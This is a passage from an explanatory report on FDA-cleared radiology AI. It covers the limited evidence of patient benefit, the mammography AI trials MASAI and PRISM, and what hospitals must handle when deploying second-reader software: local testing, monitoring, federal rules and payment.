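Harrison.ai also wants the FDA to track how often companies remove findings or narrow a product's indications in response to reviewers' feedback. The company says the agency records withdrawn applications and negative decisions but does not systematically record these reductions. This count would help settle the argument about the holds if it also included how often reviewers' questions led a company to correct a faulty test.

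## How clearance differs from proof of clinical benefit

The argument over Harrison.ai's petition was largely about how companies should measure accuracy. Even a reader study, the more demanding of the two main methods, ends when the radiologist records an answer. It does not track whether that answer led to better treatment, a needless biopsy or no change in the patient's care, and a company can usually obtain clearance without that evidence.

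### Four questions about one product

A hospital deciding whether to buy a second reader that marks lung nodules on chest X-rays could ask four questions about the software, each of which needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Does clearance answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the algorithm classify images correctly? | A standalone test on cases with known diagnoses | Usually, for the cases tested and in comparison with a predicate |
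| Do clinicians read more accurately with it? | A reader study | Often for CADe and CADx; not for triage |
| Does it work as well at this hospital? | Results from the hospital's own patients, scanners and radiologists | No |
| Do patients fare better? | A study that follows patients after the scan, ideally a randomised trial | Almost never |

Good results in one kind of test make good results in the next more likely but do not guarantee them. An accurate program may mark only the nodules that radiologists would have found anyway. A program that helped radiologists in a study may do worse on another hospital's X-ray machines. RSNA told the FDA that many radiology practices find that AI models do not perform as expected on their own patients. In the FDA-funded study, the stroke software at one of the two hospitals also performed well below its maker's figures, even on the largest arteries.

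It is harder to check whether better accuracy benefits patients. If the nodule software helps the hospital find ten more nodules, one might be an early cancer that a surgeon can remove before it spreads. Several might be harmless scars, which could lead to unnecessary CT scans and biopsies. Another might be a slow-growing cancer in a man who will die of heart failure first. Both cancers would count as correct detections in a reader study, but only the first patient would be better off.

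Clearance also doesn't show that two products on the market agree with each other, a point made in *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a November 2026 review of software that analyses plaque in the heart's arteries. A patient's plaque may appear to have grown only because the hospital that did the second scan used different software.

### Counting the evidence

Several research groups have tried to count how many authorised AI devices have supporting clinical evidence. Their results range from 0.2% to more than half, mainly because they counted different things.

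In August 2024, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues published a study of 521 authorisations. They found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them, about 43%, according to AuntMinnie's *Commercial AI devices lack clinical validation, study finds*. Of the rest, 144 had retrospective validation, which uses data collected earlier, and 148 had prospective validation, which collects new data for the study. Twenty-two had a randomised trial. The researchers' definition of clinical validation was quite generous, since a test on stored scans could count. Chouffani El Fassi told MedTech Dive that many of the technologies "legally did not need" the data, but argued that its absence could slow adoption.

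*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the FDA's public documents for all 903 devices on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices in August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that there had been none for 218, and did not address the matter for 180. Of the 505 studies, 12 were randomised, 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 193 were retrospective. The documents gave no design for the other 259, and they reported sensitivity for only 183 of the 505.

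These figures are based only on public information, and the FDA may have seen much more. Samsung's summary for its nodule software, for example, mentions a reader study but gives none of the results. The 903 devices also include some that may not need a clinical study, such as scanners and programs that only sharpen an image. The share with no clinical study is therefore probably lower among second readers than among all AI devices.

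A 2026 paper by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the devices (2.5%) to a trial on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Among radiology devices, it linked three of 1,059. Three of the 34 had a trial that tested patient outcomes, meaning that its main endpoint was one such as death, serious illness, disability or quality of life. For 28 others, the trial measured accuracy or another indirect endpoint.

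The title of Abulibdeh and colleagues' paper claims more than their method can support. They found registered trials through links in the FDA's 510(k) summaries, so they could easily miss a trial that began after clearance. They also ran an automated search of the medical literature for outcome studies, but acknowledge that they did not systematically look for unregistered validation studies. Windecker and colleagues had already found 53 prospective studies, randomised or not, among a smaller number of devices, which suggests that the registry search missed many studies. Even if ten times as many devices had outcome trials, that would still be only about 2% of the total. Abulibdeh and colleagues included no devices without AI for comparison, so their count does not show that AI is worse in this respect than other medical technology.

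### Recalls as a test of weak evidence

If weak evidence lets faulty devices through, recalls should be more common among devices without clinical validation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) had recalls, for a total of 182 recall events, and 43% of these events came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty.

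Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether the device included hardware, which is associated with more recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. A CT scanner with built-in AI might have no clinical study of the AI and then need a recall because of an electrical fault. In an unadjusted comparison, that recall would raise the recall rate for devices without clinical studies, even though a study of the AI would not have revealed the fault.

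In this second study, companies recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical study and 2.6% of those that had one, but the link was much weaker once Ren and colleagues accounted for hardware and other characteristics. After that adjustment, devices whose documents did not address clinical studies had a 39% higher rate of recall than those with a study, but the 95% credible interval ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. For a typical radiology device that includes hardware, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, again with wide, overlapping intervals.

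Recalls are therefore, at best, modest evidence that clinical studies prevent faults in imaging software, and they are no evidence about whether the software benefits patients. A company recalls a product because someone has noticed a problem with it, so a nodule program that works as designed but doesn't help any patients would not be recalled.

### The precedent of mammography CAD

This has arguably happened before, with the first generation of software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms, usually called CAD. The FDA approved the first product through a PMA in 1998, so the 510(k) process was not to blame. CAD quickly became popular in the early 2000s, according to UCLA Health, and insurers widely paid for it.

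Large studies of American practice came later and were disappointing. The National Center for Health Research cites two. It cites the first, by Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), as evidence that CAD increased recall rates and false positives with no clear effect on deaths. That study appeared nine years after the first approval, when many clinics were already using the software. In the second, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) compared digital mammograms that radiologists had read with and without CAD. They found no improvement in sensitivity, specificity or the overall cancer detection rate, and some groups of radiologists were less sensitive when they used CAD.

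The FDA cited a nearly spotless safety record when it moved these devices to Class II, but that record showed little sign of this. A hospital that judged CAD by it would have considered the product successful.

Software that helped radiologists in a study might not help them in a clinic, and one likely reason is that cancer is much rarer in the clinic. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women, five of whom have cancer, and the software marks four of the cancers but also puts a false mark on every second woman's mammogram. The radiologist sees about 500 false marks and only four correct ones. She soon learns that dismissing a mark is almost always right, and may then dismiss one of the four. She would not learn this in an enriched study, where half the women have cancer. Some radiologists may also have searched less carefully because they expected the software to catch what they missed.

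The evidence against CAD is also limited. Neither study was a randomised trial, so clinics that used CAD may have differed from other clinics in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. The software also relied on features that engineers had chosen by hand, and current AI is much more accurate, so CAD's history is no reason to expect current products to fail in the same way. That history does justify checking them in practice, and Hannah Milch, a radiologist who co-leads a large American trial of mammography AI, cites it for that purpose.

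### MASAI: the strongest trial so far

The most important evidence on current mammography AI comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, the software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists, depending on its assessment, and helped them detect cancers. Earlier analyses found a 44% reduction in reading workload and a 29% increase in cancers detected, according to ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

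More detections are not necessarily good news, because some of the extra cancers may be ones that would never have harmed the woman. The final analysis therefore focused on *interval cancers*, which screening did not detect and which came to light before the next round or within two years of the last one. These are the cancers that screening is supposed to prevent, and they are associated with higher mortality than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported these results:

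| Measure | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (larger tumours) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types (non-luminal A) | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show non-inferiority, defined in advance as an interval cancer rate in the AI group no more than 20% higher than the control group's. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its aim. The AI system also removed nearly half of the human readings.

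The study by Gommers and colleagues did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although Femtech Insider reports that the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, highlighted a "12% reduction". The groups differed by about 11 women out of roughly 53,000 in each, which could easily be chance. The company also highlighted 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers. That figure matches the study's table, but the researchers reported the breakdown by cancer type only descriptively.

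The rise in sensitivity, the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found, is statistically significant, but most of it came from extra detections rather than fewer interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group, a difference of roughly 75 to 80, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening round, and finding them earlier may well have helped. Others might never have caused symptoms. MASAI's results so far cannot distinguish between these two groups, and they do not include deaths from breast cancer.

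This result also may not apply to American hospitals. In MASAI, the software's main role was to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. No standard US label for a reading aid covers that use, and most American clinics have no second reading to remove. The trial does offer some indirect evidence that AI could help in these clinics, because if one radiologist with AI can often match two without it, that radiologist probably does better than one working alone. But MASAI had no group whose mammograms were assigned to a single radiologist without AI, which is the comparison an American clinic needs.

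### PRAIM and ScreenTrustMRI

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which reports the German PRAIM study, found a higher rate of cancer detection with AI without a higher recall rate. The study was much larger than MASAI but was not randomised. "Normal" tags on the worklist influenced which examinations radiologists read with AI, and although the researchers tried to correct for this, their correction was limited by the information they had.

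PRAIM was in one respect closer than MASAI to the use American labels describe for reading aids, because two radiologists still read every mammogram. It also had a "safety net" that resembled a second reader in the FDA's sense. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. The "normal" tags fit an American label less well, since they showed the radiologist the software's assessment before the reading started. Women in both groups had double reading, so the study does not show what the software would add for a radiologist working alone.

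A newer trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI software to identify women at high risk of breast cancer despite a negative mammogram, rather than to help radiologists read mammograms. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the selected women who then had an MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". This large effect came from combining AI selection with an additional, more sensitive scan. A clinic that bought software to mark mammograms but offered no extra MRI scans could not expect the same benefit, even if its software used a similar algorithm.

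### PRISM: a test of American practice

PRISM, the trial that most closely matches how a reading aid is used in the United States, has no reported results yet. It compares radiologists reading three-dimensional screening mammograms with and without an FDA-cleared tool. It is planned to include 400,000 examinations at six regional health systems, from Los Angeles to Boston, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*. ScreenPoint Medical's *Transpara® Breast AI Selected for $16M PRISM Randomized Controlled Trial in USA* (2025) calls PRISM the first large-scale American trial to rigorously evaluate AI in breast cancer screening. The tool is ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, which was also used in MASAI, so once PRISM is complete, similar software will have been tested in large randomised trials in two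 very different workflows.

In the PRISM trial, an automated system switches the AI on or off at random for each examination, within minutes of the technologist taking the images. Radiologists cannot sort their worklists by AI score or add the AI to an examination assigned to be read without it. If the AI is on, they see its output as soon as they open the mammogram. According to BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*, the first image on the screen is a one-page report that includes an overall risk for the examination.

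Because radiologists in PRISM see the AI's score early, PRISM is a good test of a concurrent reader but not of a second reader. If it finds a benefit, a hospital using a tool whose label requires an unaided first reading could not assume it would see the same benefit. A poor result would not show that second readers fail either, because seeing the score early might have caused it.

The trial's size seems about right. At a prevalence of 0.5%, 400,000 examinations would include about 2,000 cancers, or 1,000 in each group. A trial would need 770 cancers per group to detect the improvement in sensitivity that radiologists had with QuantX at its lower cut-off. According to the National Cancer Institute, the researchers will look at the tests that follow each mammogram, then at cancer results and patient outcomes after one year.

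The trial's design is less suited to measuring deaths, because a woman who returns for screening in the second year is randomised again and may have AI one year and not the next. If she later dies of breast cancer, it would be hard to attribute her death to either kind of reading. The same radiologists also read both kinds of examination, and may become better or worse at unaided reading after seeing the AI's output on half their cases. The researchers chose this design partly to measure how each radiologist changes with experience.

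PRISM began on 15 October 2025. It was still recruiting when its registry entry was last updated that November, according to AI Analytics' *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*. Data collection for the main outcomes is due to finish in March 2028, and the whole study in March 2030.

### The case for relying on reader studies

The best argument against requiring trials like these before the FDA clears assistive software is that the radiologist still reads every image. If a second reader misses a nodule, the patient has already had an ordinary reading. If it marks a blood vessel by mistake, the radiologist can dismiss the mark. The software can do harm, but much less than a program that reads alone, so it seems reasonable to ask for less evidence. RSNA, which strongly defends premarket review, also wants oversight to be proportional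 to risk.

Trials are also slow. The first women joined MASAI in April 2021, and the interval cancer results appeared almost five years later, in January 2026. A company that updates its model twice a year could have released nine new versions in that time. Abulibdeh and colleagues want many more trials but acknowledge that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. If the FDA had required interval cancer results before clearance, American clinics might now have only products from 2021 to choose from.

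A trial may also be unnecessary if other research has already shown that finding the disease earlier helps. Suppose doctors know that removing a certain kind of small lung cancer prolongs life, and a reader study shows that radiologists find more of these cancers with the software. It would be strange to withhold the software until a new trial showed again that the surgery works. Hospitals use much the same reasoning when they buy better scanners.

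This argument depends on whether the extra cancers the software finds resemble those in the earlier research. If they are mainly smaller and slower-growing, the benefit of treating them could be much lower. The argument is strongest for conditions such as a large pneumothorax, where a missed case can quickly become dangerous and treatment clearly works.

### The case that they are not enough

Critics mainly object that assistive software is low-risk only if radiologists treat it as no more than an aid. Experiments on automation bias suggest that many do not, and mammography CAD shows that an improvement in a study can disappear in practice. In a national screening programme, even a small increase in false alarms would mean needless tests for thousands of healthy women.

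Companies also have little reason to run a trial once their product is on sale. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors in AI start-ups care far more about FDA clearance than about clinical benefit, and that insurers reward clearance regardless of evidence on outcomes. A company that pays for a trial risks a bad result, while a competitor that doesn't can go on selling. This may explain why so few companies volunteer to run trials, and it gives less reason to expect good evidence later.

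The National Center for Health Research wants evidence of meaningful patient outcomes for tools that form part of clinical decisions, particularly for stroke triage, cancer detection and emergency alerts. Abulibdeh and colleagues instead propose that companies test their software on varied existing data before clearance, in a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and then in a trial of at least 2,000 patients that measures outcomes important to patients.

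Two thousand participants are far too few for a screening study, because only about ten women would have breast cancer at a prevalence of 0.5%. MASAI had more than 50 times as many participants and still could not show whether interval cancers fell. Two thousand might be plenty for stroke software, because a much larger share of the patients have the disease and disability is apparent within months. A single minimum for all AI devices would either be too low to be useful for some or make studies of others needlessly expensive.

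Lee and colleagues suggest another compromise, in which a clearance expires unless the company produces confirmatory data. This would let patients benefit from promising software early and give the company a strong reason to finish its study. It would be a large change from 2020, when the FDA declined even to require routine postmarket data for CADe.

Software is unusually well suited to randomised trials, because a hospital can switch it on for one patient and off for the next, as PRISM does. PRISM has a $16 million award from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence*, or about $40 per examination. That is cheap for a randomised trial of this size, but few start-ups could afford $16 million for each product. A good reader study followed by a shared trial of this kind seems a reasonable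 standard for assistive software that leaves the full human reading in place. It would be a poor standard for software that hospitals use so that radiologists read fewer images, because patients would lose the ordinary reading that makes the weaker evidence tolerable.

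## What the label leaves to hospitals and radiologists

The FDA regulates companies that sell imaging software much more closely than hospitals that use it, so many of the label's instructions have an effect only if someone at the hospital follows them. The imaginary second reader for lung nodules, for example, is labeled for adults' chest X-rays from two manufacturers' machines, and for use after the radiologist has finished an unaided reading. A hospital that buys it has to decide which X-rays to send it, when to show its marks, who may use them and how to check that the software works.

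### Matching the product to the hospital

Suppose the hospital takes 40,000 chest X-rays a year, including 3,000 of children and 9,000 on portable machines from a third manufacturer. If those two groups don't overlap, the label covers 28,000 X-rays. A hospital that budgeted for all 40,000 would either pay for 12,000 analyses it shouldn't run or run them off-label.

IT staff can enforce limits on patient age and machine model with routing rules, which read both from the data attached to each image. The radiologist has to apply other limits, such as Samsung's exclusion of patients with other lung lesions.

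The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the College's council approved in May 2026, recommends keeping an inventory of every AI model in use. The inventory should include routing rules, model versions, instructions for use, local test results and training logs. Some hospitals have lacked more basic information. In a 2022 survey, 35% of hospitals using imaging AI did not specify whether the FDA had cleared their products, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025).

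### Making the marks appear at the right time

Whether a tool is actually used as a second reader depends largely on the viewer, the program in which radiologists open studies. Imaging software often returns its marks as an extra set of images attached to the study. If the hospital's viewer displays everything as soon as the study opens, radiologists see the marks during their first read, and the hospital is using the tool as a concurrent reader.

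IT staff can leave the marked images out of the opening layout, so that the radiologist has to open them separately. Some systems may also be able to hold the marks back until she has recorded a preliminary answer. Holding them back is closer to how companies test second readers, but it adds a step to every X-ray, and a busy department may soon stop doing it.

The marks can also reach the radiologist by other routes, such as a thumbnail at the edge of the screen or a worklist column that counts findings. An emergency doctor might open the marked image in the patient's record and phone the radiologist about it before she has looked at it. The College's practice parameter advises practices to consider who can see the output and whether it enters the record before a qualified user has reviewed it. It does not address when the marks should appear on the radiologist's screen, which is surprising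 because the reading protocol on a second reader's label depends on that timing.

Speed also matters. If the software takes four minutes to analyze a normal chest X-ray and the radiologist signs it off in one, the results arrive too late for a second look. To prevent this, the hospital would have to keep X-rays off the worklist until the analysis is ready, or hold back the reports.

An X-ray may also have no marks because the software failed to analyse it, as happened with some scans in the FDA-funded stroke study. The practice parameter encourages manufacturers to show the status of each analysis and the reason for any rejection, so a buyer can reasonably ask for both.

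### Training the people who use it

A CADe label must describe suitable training. In 2020 the FDA declined to require periodic retraining, so the hospital must decide how to handle new staff, residents and radiologists who have forgotten the course. The American College of Radiology's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information* requires sites that want the College's recognition to document their training procedures and give users the instructions for use.

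The practice parameter defines a "qualified end-user" as a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without the software and judge whether its output is valid. This would rule out a doctor who needs the software's marks to read the X-ray.

It would make sense for a demonstration of the software to include cases it got wrong. Showing only successes would resemble the study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists ten correct suggestions to build their trust before giving them bad advice.

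### A local test with 50 nodules

Christoph Wald of the American College of Radiology told HIT Consultant (2024) that even an FDA-cleared product "must be tested locally to ensure it works safely and as intended". *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology departments, recommends testing a tool first on stored images from the institution's own patients, then in a limited trial, before deploying it fully.

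Patients who had a chest CT soon after their X-ray are a better source of test cases than a search of old reports for the word "nodule", because the CT can reveal nodules that the radiologist missed on the X-ray. The search is the easiest method, but it finds only nodules that radiologists noticed, and a second reader is supposed to help with the others. The hospital might, for example, collect 50 X-rays with a nodule and 200 without one, all within the product's indications.

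The software marks 42 of the 50 nodules, a sensitivity of 84%. The simplest formula for a 95% confidence interval gives:

0.84 ± 1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 50) = 0.84 ± 0.10

That is 74% to 94%. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 71% to 92%. The table uses the Wilson method to show how the interval would narrow with more cases.

| X-rays with a nodule | Nodules marked | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
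|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 84% | 71% to 92% |
| 100 | 84 | 84% | 76% to 90% |
| 200 | 168 | 84% | 78% to 88% |
| 400 | 336 | 84% | 80% to 87% |

If the maker reported a sensitivity of 90%, the result from 50 cases is compatible with that figure, but also with a true sensitivity of 75%, at which the software would miss two and a half times as many nodules. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many cases.

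Subgroups are even harder to assess. Suppose 25 of the nodules were imaged on each of two manufacturers' machines, and the software marks 22 from one manufacturer and 20 from the other. The sensitivities are 88% and 80%, but the 95% confidence intervals run from 70% to 96% and from 61% to 91%, so the hospital has learned almost nothing about which manufacturer's machines the software works better with.

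Such a test is still worth doing because it can catch a serious failure. The practice parameter recommends agreeing on acceptable performance before the evaluation, which keeps a hospital from lowering its standard after seeing a disappointing result. If software must find at least 40 of 50 nodules to pass, it would pass about 99% of the time with a true sensitivity of 90%, about a quarter of the time at 75%, and almost never at 60%. Sensitivity might be that low if the software handles the hospital's image format badly.

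The hospital can estimate the extra work from the 200 X-rays without nodules. If the software puts a false mark on 30 of them, the false-mark rate is 15%, with a confidence interval from 11% to 21%. If the hospital takes 28,000 X-rays a year, most of them without nodules, its radiologists would have very roughly 3,000 to 6,000 false alarms to dismiss.

If the software performs poorly in a test on stored images, the hospital may be able to adjust the cut-off. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends adjusting the cut-off when needed, but recalibrating the software only where this is "supported and legally permissible". The test covers only the software, not how the hospital's radiologists respond to it.

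### Monitoring it in routine use

Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe. The most common way to monitor AI was to go back and compare its results with the radiology reports by hand. The interviewees complained that they lacked time and resources, and some vendors could not explain how to monitor their own products.

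The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry automates the comparison. A language model extracts the findings from de-identified reports, and the registry measures how often they agree with the AI's output and compares each site with others. The college's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* lists 12 uses that the registry supports. The list includes brain bleeds, pneumothorax and breast density, but not breast cancer or lung nodules.

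This comparison works better for triage than for second readers, because a radiologist who has seen a second reader's marks may have changed her report in response. If she accepts a false mark, the software and the report agree, and the registry counts that as a success. Agreement could therefore rise because radiologists have started to defer to the software. Saving the radiologist's first reading before the marks appear would largely solve this problem, which is another reason to configure the viewer that way.

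A hospital can also track the share of X-rays the software marks, even without knowing which marks are right. Suppose the software analyses 540 X-rays a week and normally marks 16% of them, or about 86. Chance alone would almost always keep the weekly count between 61 and 112. If new settings on an X-ray machine pushed the rate up to 24%, the count would jump to about 130, and staff would notice within a week. They would then have to find the cause, which might be the machine or a different mix of patients.

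A slow loss of sensitivity would not show up this way, because correct marks are only a small part of the weekly count.

Even a large institution can be slow to focus on monitoring its algorithms. A Mayo Clinic team formed in 2019 has put 17 of its own into radiology practice, but *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the increased focus on monitoring them as recent.

### When the software or the hospital changes

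After launch, the hospital can run each new version of the tool on the 250 test X-rays before radiologists start using it. Even if overall sensitivity rises, staff should look at any nodules that the old version found and the new one misses, since these might all be small or appear on X-rays from the same machine.

The practice parameter says manufacturers should notify customers before deploying a new version and supply release notes. Because this is only guidance, a hospital would be wise to put both requirements in the contract, particularly if the vendor runs the software on its own servers and can update it overnight. Someone must also compare the new instructions with the old ones, in case the indications or reading protocol have changed.

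Changes the hospital makes can also cause problems. A new X-ray machine may not be on the tool's compatibility list, and a viewer upgrade may restore the default layout, which shows the AI's marks from the start.

### What federal law requires of facilities

Three federal rules are especially relevant to facilities that use this kind of software, but none of them requires the local test described above.

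The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms. Under 21 CFR 900.12, that physician needs a licence, specific training and continuing experience, generally at least 960 mammograms over two years. Each report must name the physician who interpreted the mammogram. A clinic therefore can't replace its only reader with software, even if it is willing to use the product off-label. The rule also requires facilities to follow up positive mammograms and compare them with biopsy results, which gives breast clinics outcome data that many other imaging departments lack. Clinics could use this data to compare results before and after introducing AI, although the rule doesn't require it.

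Under 21 CFR part 803, hospitals and many outpatient imaging centres, but not physicians' offices, must file a report when they learn of information that reasonably suggests a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. This includes deaths and injuries that result from user error. The facility has ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer.

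This rule is poorly suited to second readers. If the radiologist and the software both miss a nodule, and the patient returns two years later with advanced cancer, it is debatable whether the software contributed to the harm, since the radiologist had already missed the nodule without it. The hospital may not check what the software displayed at the time. If the software malfunctions but nobody is hurt, the hospital may report it but doesn't have to.

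The newest of the three rules, 45 CFR 92.210 (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024), prohibits health programmes that receive federal funding from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". The term is broad enough to include imaging AI. Since May 2025, these programmes have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of those characteristics as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

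Software that estimates bone age from an X-ray and the child's sex clearly has such an input. A nodule program that uses only the image arguably does not, so the duty to identify and reduce risk may not cover it, but the general ban still does. If the software missed far more nodules in women than in men, the hospital could not assume it had complied with the ban just because the software did not use the patient's sex as an input.

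A federal court vacated parts of the wider rule that concerned gender identity in October 2025, but other parts still stand, according to PolicyRisk's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule* (2026). Section 92.210 was still in the regulations in July 2026.

### What professional bodies recommend

Professional guidance goes much further than these rules, but federal law does not require hospitals to follow it. The College describes its practice parameter as an educational tool and warns against using it to establish a legal standard of care, though a court may still find it informative.

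The College has also run a recognition programme called ARCH-AI since June 2024. To take part, a site attests that it follows practices such as local testing and documented training. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined.

The College plans to replace ARCH-AI with formal accreditation, but it needed a practice parameter first, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*. Tessa Cook, who chairs the College's informatics commission, writes that its council has approved the development of AI accreditation and a committee is working on it. The council is expected to approve the programme itself in spring 2027, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program*. Accreditation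 would be voluntary at first but may later become mandatory. Medicare already requires accreditation of the outpatient suppliers it pays for CT and MRI scans.

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, issued broader guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists the guidance's seven elements, which include governance, quality monitoring, bias assessment and training. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, hospitals should ask vendors how they validated a product and whether it can be validated locally.

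The guidance also recommends reporting AI safety events confidentially to independent organisations (*New guidance on responsible use of AI*, 2026). These reports could include near misses that part 803 does not cover, such as a software failure that a radiologist noticed in time.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary AI certification for health care organisations. It does not validate individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Hackensack Meridian Health announced in July that it was the first health system to be certified (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). A patient can take certification as evidence that a health system has a process for overseeing AI, but not that a particular nodule detector works there.

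### How many hospitals test and monitor

Pew's survey has the most detailed American figures on imaging AI, though they date from 2022. The table covers hospitals that were using FDA-cleared products. The rows do not add up to 100% because Pew did not report every response.

| Practice | All tools | Some tools | No tools | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received information on training and validation data | 34% | 20% | 13% | 23% |
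| Tested on images from their own patients | 26% | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Piloted before wide use | 26% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| Consulted hospitals already using the tool | 28% | 18% | 16% | 26% |

Only about a quarter of these hospitals tested every tool on their own patients' images. After launch, 31% monitored their tools at set intervals, 34% did so periodically or when problems arose, and 23% did not monitor them.

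The many "not sure" answers may partly reflect who answered the survey. Respondents included chiefs of staff and former chief medical officers, and only 18% consulted the chief of radiology, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence for Radiology Study Methodology* (2025). Some hospitals may have tested their tools without the respondent knowing. But in another 2022 survey, which Chow and colleagues cite, 58.4% of 185 respondents said they did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

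More recent figures look better but concern other software, mostly models that predict, for example, which patients will deteriorate. In 2024, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in their electronic records evaluated at least some models for accuracy, and 79% evaluated or monitored them after launch, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*.

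Imaging AI may not get the same attention as record-based models. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025. Of those, 73% got it only from sources other than their electronic records vendor, so the staff and systems that check the record-based models may never check the imaging AI.

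### Who pays for the second look

Lack of payment probably explains much of the missing testing. Providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI, as the American College of Radiology told the FDA. At three minutes per X-ray, a radiologist would need twelve and a half hours to go through the 250 test X-rays, and collecting the cases and checking the CT scans would take additional time.

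Payment also affects the reading protocol. Medicare used to pay extra for CAD on mammograms, but since 2017 the billing codes for mammography have included it. A clinic now receives the same amount whether its radiologist reads alone, uses a concurrent reader or takes a full second look. If the second look adds 30 seconds to each of 60 mammograms a day, the radiologist loses half an hour for no extra income. A concurrent reader may save time, so bundled payment favours it even where a second reader would be more accurate.

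AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports on a survey of 215 breast imaging specialists. About 47% had AI for detecting cancer, and 53.3% named cost as a barrier to adoption, more than named any other barrier.

A separate billing code could pay for the extra time. The American Medical Association, which maintains the codes, has distinguished between reading orders by creating two temporary codes for CAD on chest X-rays, one for analysis done alongside the primary interpretation and one for analysis done separately. Temporary codes do not guarantee payment, and a permanent code requires widespread use, published evidence and, where the law demands it, FDA clearance. Separate payment can also lead to widespread use of software before anyone knows whether it helps, as happened with the first mammography CAD.

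Some imaging centres instead charge the patient for an AI review that insurance does not cover. Suppose 3,000 of a clinic's 10,000 screening patients pay $40 each. The $120,000 could cover the software and pay a second radiologist to look at mammograms on which the first radiologist and the software disagree, which is more than a second-reader label requires. But the other 7,000 women would get an ordinary reading, and the radiologist would have to switch between two protocols. The clinic would also struggle to tell whether the AI was helping, because women who pay for an extra review may have a different risk of cancer from those who don't.

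## Who is liable when the reading is wrong

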